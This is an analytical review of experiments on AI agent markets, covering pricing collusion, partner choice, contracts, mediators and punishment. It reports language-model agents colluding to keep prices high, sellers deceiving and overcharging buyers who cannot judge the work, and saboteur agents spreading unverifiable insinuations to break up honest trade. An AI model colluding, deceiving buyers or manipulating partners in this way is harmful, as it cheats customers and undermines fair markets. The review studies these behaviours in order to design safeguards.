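A cartel struggles to keep prices high when a member or an outsider undercuts it. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and prices range from 0, the competitive level, to 1. A person replaces one of N pricing agents and, over time, earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned. If the replaced agent had been earning no more than the median, the average market price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N. This upper bound is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred.

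The result assumes that the other agents planned their strategies without knowing who would break away. If they can adapt to the particular seller that breaks away, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. An experiment with people in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) is consistent with the main result. Participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that colludes with copies of itself. Fewer did so over time, and the market became more competitive than it would have been without the algorithm.

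Customers can also leave. The effect on the ten buyers depends on what else they can get. Suppose an alternative becomes available, either from an outside seller or by compiling the data themselves. The cartel then picks its most profitable price that doesn't exceed the alternative:

| Cost of the alternative | Cartel's price | Sellers gain | Buyers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 4 | 18 | 22 |
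| 3 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |

Buyers benefit even if none of them uses the alternative. At 2.5, the cartel does better by dropping its price to 2 and winning back the four buyers it had priced out.

Most pricing experiments replace buyers with a formula, but Agrawal and colleagues used five buying agents and five selling agents, all of which could refuse a trade. Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices, and the average price rose from $87.71 to $90.52. But they made less profit, $451 compared with $613, presumably because buyers turned down more offers, though results varied so much that the difference could be chance. When the sellers' CEO sent a message threatening to shut down those with low margins, the price rose to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was watching made almost no difference to sellers under that pressure. The agents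 ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model.

Customers have to notice a better offer before they can leave for it, so buying agents that accept the first offer they receive won't discipline sellers. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers, without any agreement, each learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents. If the platform decides which sellers an agent sees, the agent may never come across a seller that undercuts the others.

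### When exit protects it

None of the pricing experiments let sellers expel one another, so this part of the argument rests on inference. The power to expel a seller helps a cartel only as much as expulsion raises that seller's costs. Suppose the two sellers belong to a larger ring whose members pool their port records, and the ring expels anyone who charges less than 4. An expelled seller has to collect the records itself, which raises its cost per file from 1 to 3. It would lose money at any price below 3, so the ring can charge just under 3 and keep every customer. If expulsion raised the seller's cost only to 1.2, the ring could charge no more than about 1.2 without losing customers to it.

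An honest seller that refuses to join a ring looks exactly like a cheat to the ring's members. They don't have to hate price-cutters to punish them, because each member has a selfish reason to stop supplying a rival that takes its customers, just as the victim of a bad file has a selfish reason to leave.

Better reputation systems would not solve this and could make it worse. If sellers rate one another, a ring can give bad ratings to any seller that undercuts it, and agents that trust the ratings will avoid the cheapest honest seller. Ratings only from buyers are safer, provided the ring can't pose as buyers. Permanent identities stop a cheat from returning under a new name, but they also let a cartel recognize a seller it has already expelled.

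## How does partner choice compare with punishment, contracts and mediators?

Leaving a cheat takes away only its future trade. In the data swap, a cheat loses only 18 even if everyone excludes it permanently, so a self-interested agent holding 50 of its partner's money will steal it. Punishment, contracts and mediators can deter or prevent some thefts of this size, but they require more than partner choice does.

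### What each mechanism needs

Punishment here means an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce a cheat's. It can deter strangers, because the penalty doesn't depend on future trade. If giving up 1 unit takes 3 from a cheat, giving up a third of a unit is enough to cancel the gain from sending junk. But a victim that never expects to meet the cheat again gains nothing by punishing it, and bystanders would rather leave the punishing to others, which researchers call the second-order free-rider problem.

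In a contract, agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose that in the data swap, any agent that sends junk must pay its partner 1.5. Cheating a cooperator then yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Sending good records to a cheat yields −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, more than the 0 from sending junk back. Sending good records is then the better choice whatever the partner does, even if the two never meet again.

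A mediator is a third party that acts for agents under a rule they know beforehand. For example, it could send good records for both agents if both delegate to it, and junk for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 0 by acting for itself. If its partner doesn't, the agent loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator sends junk, which is the agent's best move anyway.

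| Mechanism | Who has to detect cheating | Who bears the cost | What a cheat loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | The victim | The victim, if it has to search | Trade with the victim |
| Retaliation | The victim | The victim, if cooperation could have resumed | Gains from this partnership |
| Reputation | The victim, whom others must believe | Whoever reports and keeps records | Trade with all who hear |
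| Paid punishment | The punisher | The punisher | Whatever the punisher can take or destroy |
| Contract | Whoever rules on a breach | The parties, through fees and delay | The penalty, if anyone can collect it |
| Mediator | The mediator, before the exchange | The users, through fees | The chance to cheat |

A contract deters the theft of 50 only if the expected penalty is at least 50. If the victim can prove half of all breaches, the penalty has to be 100, paid from a deposit or by an owner that a court can reach. A mediator can hold the 50 until the seller delivers, but if it can't tell good records from junk, the seller can still collect the money for a worthless file. The buyer could also pay in three instalments of about 17 each, making each possible theft just small enough for the threat of permanent exclusion to deter it.

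Leaving, retaliation and ratings also can't deal with cheating that stays hidden, because they all depend on a victim noticing something wrong. An agent that is about to shut down has no future trade to lose, but it can still lose a deposit. Penalties don't make an incompetent agent more capable, but a contract can at least provide compensation for its customers. Colluding agents will readily sign a contract or use a mediator, so only a rule that someone enforces on behalf of those they harm can help.

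### The same agents under four mechanisms

*CoopEval* tests how well language-model agents use these mechanisms. Six models, told to maximize their own points, played four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, each of two sellers gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that benefits them all.

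In single encounters, five of the six models defected almost every time. The sixth, GPT-4o (from 2024), cooperated about half the time in three games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The scores below are averages over all six models, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages across games come from the paper, and the scores for single games come from rescaling its payoff tables in the same way.

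| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Reputation: partner's record | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Reputation: also past partners' records | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
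| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the best average, but most of their lead over repetition came from the last two games. Repetition came close to contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, the game behind the data swap, and did better than them in the trust game. It did much worse in the public goods game, perhaps because a player can't retaliate against one free-rider without also hurting the third player.

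Weaker models account for much of the remaining gap. In a simulated population where models that earned more became more common, repetition reached 0.992, mediation 1.000 and contracts 0.999, while agents with no mechanism fell to 0.021. So capable agents that face each other repeatedly may not need a third party.

The low scores for reputation are weak evidence about partner choice, because the game gave each agent a random new partner every round and no agent could refuse or leave. An agent could respond to a partner's bad record only by defecting, which damaged its own record. Agents did worse when they could also see the records of their partner's past partners, although this information should have helped them tell punishment from cheating. They even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. The paper mentions games in which an agent can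 keep its partner or look for another, but doesn't test one.

Contracts and mediators scored high in a test where the software collected every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, without errors or fees. The test therefore shows that agents can design, choose and follow good rules, but not that anyone could enforce those rules in an open market. Tewolde suggests that contracts may have done best because agents can easily see how a contract changes their decision.

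Contracts can also shift points between agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while three other models averaged over 1.6. A high total payoff therefore doesn't guarantee that every agent benefits, though Claude's result varied widely over three runs.

### Paying agents to punish

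Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) studied punishment and partner choice together in an earlier paper, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. They trained groups of five reinforcement learners on the prisoner's dilemma. In some groups, agents picked partners by a public reputation score and then played ten rounds with them. As in the study by Anastassacos and colleagues, the chosen partner could not refuse.

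After each round, an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), an agent in another pair (third-party punishment), or either, depending on the group. The punisher lost 10 and the target lost 3. Agents received a bonus for punishing a defector but not for punishing a cooperator.

With a bonus of 7, punishing a defector still lost the punisher 3. The agents stopped punishing, and cooperation failed in every group, including those in which agents could pick their partners. With a bonus of 12, punishing a defector earned 2, and all six combinations led to mostly cooperative groups:

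- Direct punishment alone produced somewhat less cooperation than the other forms. Adding partner choice raised cooperation a little and smoothed out its ups and downs, though about a tenth of agents still defected.
- Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, but agents went on punishing some cooperators, which wasted part of the gains. Adding partner choice slowed learning slightly.
- Both forms together produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes, but also the lowest total reward, because agents had twice as many chances to punish wrongly.

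Direct punishment with partner choice earned the highest total reward, since these agents learned to punish only defectors and then rarely needed to.

These results depend heavily on the bonus. A punisher received 12 although the defector lost only 3, so the other 9 had to come from outside the group. The simulation also determined which punishments were just. To copy this arrangement, a market would need a fund to pay the bonuses and a judge to decide which punishments deserve them.

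The failure with the smaller bonus may reflect short training rather than a weakness of partner choice. Agents that had given up punishing could still pick partners by reputation, but Dasgupta and Musolesi trained them for only 2,000 episodes. The learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study needed about 10,000 to cooperate widely, although the episodes differ between the two studies. Dasgupta and Musolesi also state that reputation and partner choice do little in large populations, but their experiments had at most 30 agents and can't settle this.

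### Eighteen traders and sixteen cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared more mechanisms in a more complex market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own.

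Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours, and at least three of them made each good it needed. It remembered how every partner had treated it and could warn the whole market in public messages. Agents could therefore switch suppliers in every condition, including the baseline, which offered only messages. One condition also let them cut links and request new ones, using public reputation scores.

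The researchers added four agents that always cheated after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, when cheats made up 47% of the market. The table shows what the average honest agent earned:

| Rule | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 | +29% |
| Changing neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 | +12% |
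| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 | +7% |
| Messages only (baseline) | 318 | 283 | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 | −30% |
| Paid punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 | −43% |

The mediator charged no fee, and neither side could cheat once both had delegated a trade to it. Agents used it for 58% of trades. Changing neighbours came second. Reputation scores alone did worse than messages, but agents who had scores and could also change neighbours earned 22% more than agents with only scores. This fits the distinction between knowing about a cheat and being able to avoid it, which *CoopEval* does not test.

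The baseline also held up surprisingly well. Honest agents earned only 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, although nearly half the market was cheating by then. But these cheats were easy to spot because they cheated every time. An agent that behaved well for 50 rounds before cheating would be a harder test.

Contracts did worse than in *CoopEval*, mainly because proposing, reviewing and signing each one was cumbersome. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts, of which about 30% never took effect. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents broke 21%, despite a penalty of 6. They completed less than a quarter as many trades as in the baseline. The court charged 1 to file a complaint and paid a successful victim 3, but victims seldom used it. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of paid punishment to free-riding, since each agent preferred to let others pay.

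These figures come from a single run per rule. When the researchers replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with language-model agents told to sabotage it, the first version of this attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. If an attack can raise earnings that much, the 12% lead for changing neighbours could be luck. The losses under the court and paid punishment are harder to dismiss as luck.

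The most effective saboteurs lowered earnings by 13%. They cited real trades and added insinuations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. In the first 50 rounds of this attack, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. A mediator can guarantee a trade, but it can't stop agents from abandoning good partners because of gossip. Markets that rely entirely on partner choice may be more vulnerable to this attack, but the researchers tested it only in the mediated market.

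### When buyers can't judge the work

In the markets discussed so far, a cheated agent knew immediately that it had been cheated. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* studies a market where cheating is harder to detect. Four GPT-5.1 buyers each have a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the four GPT-5.1 sellers can tell which. Treating a big problem costs the seller 6, and treating a small one costs 2. Solving either is worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer sees whether its problem was solved, but it may not know that it paid for the expensive treatment and got the cheap one.

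In each round, a buyer could choose any seller or leave the market and receive 1.6. In a single-round market, the most reliable rule was liability, which required sellers to solve the problem. All buyers took part under liability, whatever the sellers' objective. When sellers were told to maximize their own payoff, no buyer took part without it. Under the paper's payoffs, the group earns a total of 24 with liability, compared with 6.4 when all four buyers stay out. Self-interested sellers still overcharged under liability, but this moved money from buyers to sellers without reducing the total.

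Over 16 rounds, the freedom to change sellers brought prices down but didn't make sellers honest. Letting buyers recognize individual sellers had opposite effects depending on the sellers' instructions:

| Sellers' instructions | Buyers' total income, sellers anonymous | Buyers' total income, sellers recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | $160 | $55 |
| No stated objective | $103 | $184 |

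Partner choice could have reduced some of this fraud, because buyers knew they had received bad service when their problems remained unsolved, but they chose mostly by price. Sellers also had less reason to protect their reputations because they knew which round was the last, which made this a hard test for reputation. The largest gains came from instructing sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff. The market then earned $340 to $350, compared with $150 to $320 otherwise. But buyers in an open market can't rewrite a seller's instructions, and sellers that cared only about the total payoff lost money. The study didn't test liability over 16 rounds, so it doesn't show how liability would compare with switching sellers in a lasting market.

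*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a system in which 25 agents from five model families do real work. Each agent receives two tasks per round and must hire other agents to do them. The agent posting a task chooses among sealed bids or rejects them all, so it can change contractors at every task. After seeing the work, it chooses to pay anywhere from half to the full price. Diagon adds the share paid to both sides' public records.

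After 24 rounds, agents in the market had 3.2 times the wealth of agents that did all their own tasks, and the average quality of work was 0.55 compared with 0.46. Many agents formed mutual partnerships, hiring each other far more often than chance would predict. But about 42% of deals ended in a dispute, meaning the poster paid less than 95%, and this share did not fall.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of trade. Under the paper's profit formula, a poster collects the full reward for a task however badly the contractor does it, while an agent working alone earns in proportion to its score. The average score was 0.46, so this difference alone could roughly double income before costs. The formula also gave posters no direct financial reason to avoid poor contractors, so Diagon is a weak test of whether the threat of leaving improves quality.

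None of the changes that Liu and colleagues tried improved the market on every measure. When agents could see each other's model family, the share of trade between families fell from 86% to 67%. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes, because honest posters refused to pay in full for bad work. Removing the three poorest agents every three rounds, instead of one every six, made every measure worse. Liu and colleagues ran each of these changes only once, and they never removed the public records alone or the payment floor alone, so the results don't show which rule keeps the market going.

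### How decentralized are these systems?

Agents can leave or retaliate without an institution as long as they can recognize each other. Every other arrangement here relies on something the agents share. In Ng and Shen's market, the software gave each agent one permanent identity and recorded every act of cheating correctly, which made changing neighbours look easier than it would be in an open system. In Diagon, posters judge the work themselves, but the platform runs the auctions, keeps the records and guarantees contractors half their price.

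Real markets still need the same institutions. Someone has to keep the agent register, issue identities that cheats can't swap for new ones, and hold deposits. A program on a blockchain can release money when a file arrives, but it can't check whether last quarter's shipping prices are correct unless someone supplies the answer. Whoever supplies it is acting as a judge, like the escrow operator for x402 payments, even if its title is "oracle" or "validator".

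Agents that use registers and payment records still judge for themselves who cheated, whereas escrow with disputes, liability rules and courts give that decision to someone else. In most working systems, agents therefore choose their own partners but rely on central institutions to prove who they are and settle disagreements. *Ev-Trust* (2025) proposes a decentralized trust mechanism for language-model service markets and describes robust trust among possibly hostile agents as an open challenge.

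### Light support or stronger rules?

Light support would mean providing lasting identities, honest records and a right to refuse, and letting agents decide the rest. The case for it is strongest for small, frequent trades whose quality the buyer can check. Institutions take time and money. The median x402 payment is one cent, so even a tiny filing fee would exceed most possible claims, whereas an agent can drop a seller for almost nothing. In Ng and Shen's market, three of the four mechanisms that did worse than plain messages involved paying, signing or filing something. RepuNet's agents also reached high cooperation with only opinions, gossip and the freedom to cut ties, though its prompts may have helped.

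Stronger rules are easier to justify than partner choice when a single theft is large, when the damage falls on outsiders, or when buyers don't use their freedom to switch sellers. The GPT-5.1 buyers, the clearest example of the last problem, could leave bad sellers but mostly didn't. A liability rule protects such buyers even if they choose badly. Similarly, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that enforcing warrants reduced deception by sellers in the TruthMarketTwin simulation.

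These positions are partly compatible, because a market can apply different rules to different trades. It could leave one-cent purchases to partner choice, require escrow above some threshold, and impose liability where buyers can't assess what they bought. The escrow threshold should depend on what a cheat stands to lose. In the data swap, partner choice protects up to 18 if everyone excludes a cheat for good, but only 1.8 if the cheat only has to repeat one round of trust-building. If it's unclear how reliably agents share news of cheating, the threshold should be closer to 1.8.

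Agents could also choose between competing mediators, so a biased or careless one would lose customers. But a mediator that holds 50 for each of a thousand buyers can steal 50,000 at once. The threat of losing customers would deter it only if their future fees were worth more than that, so large mediators need security deposits, audits or court enforcement, much as banks do.
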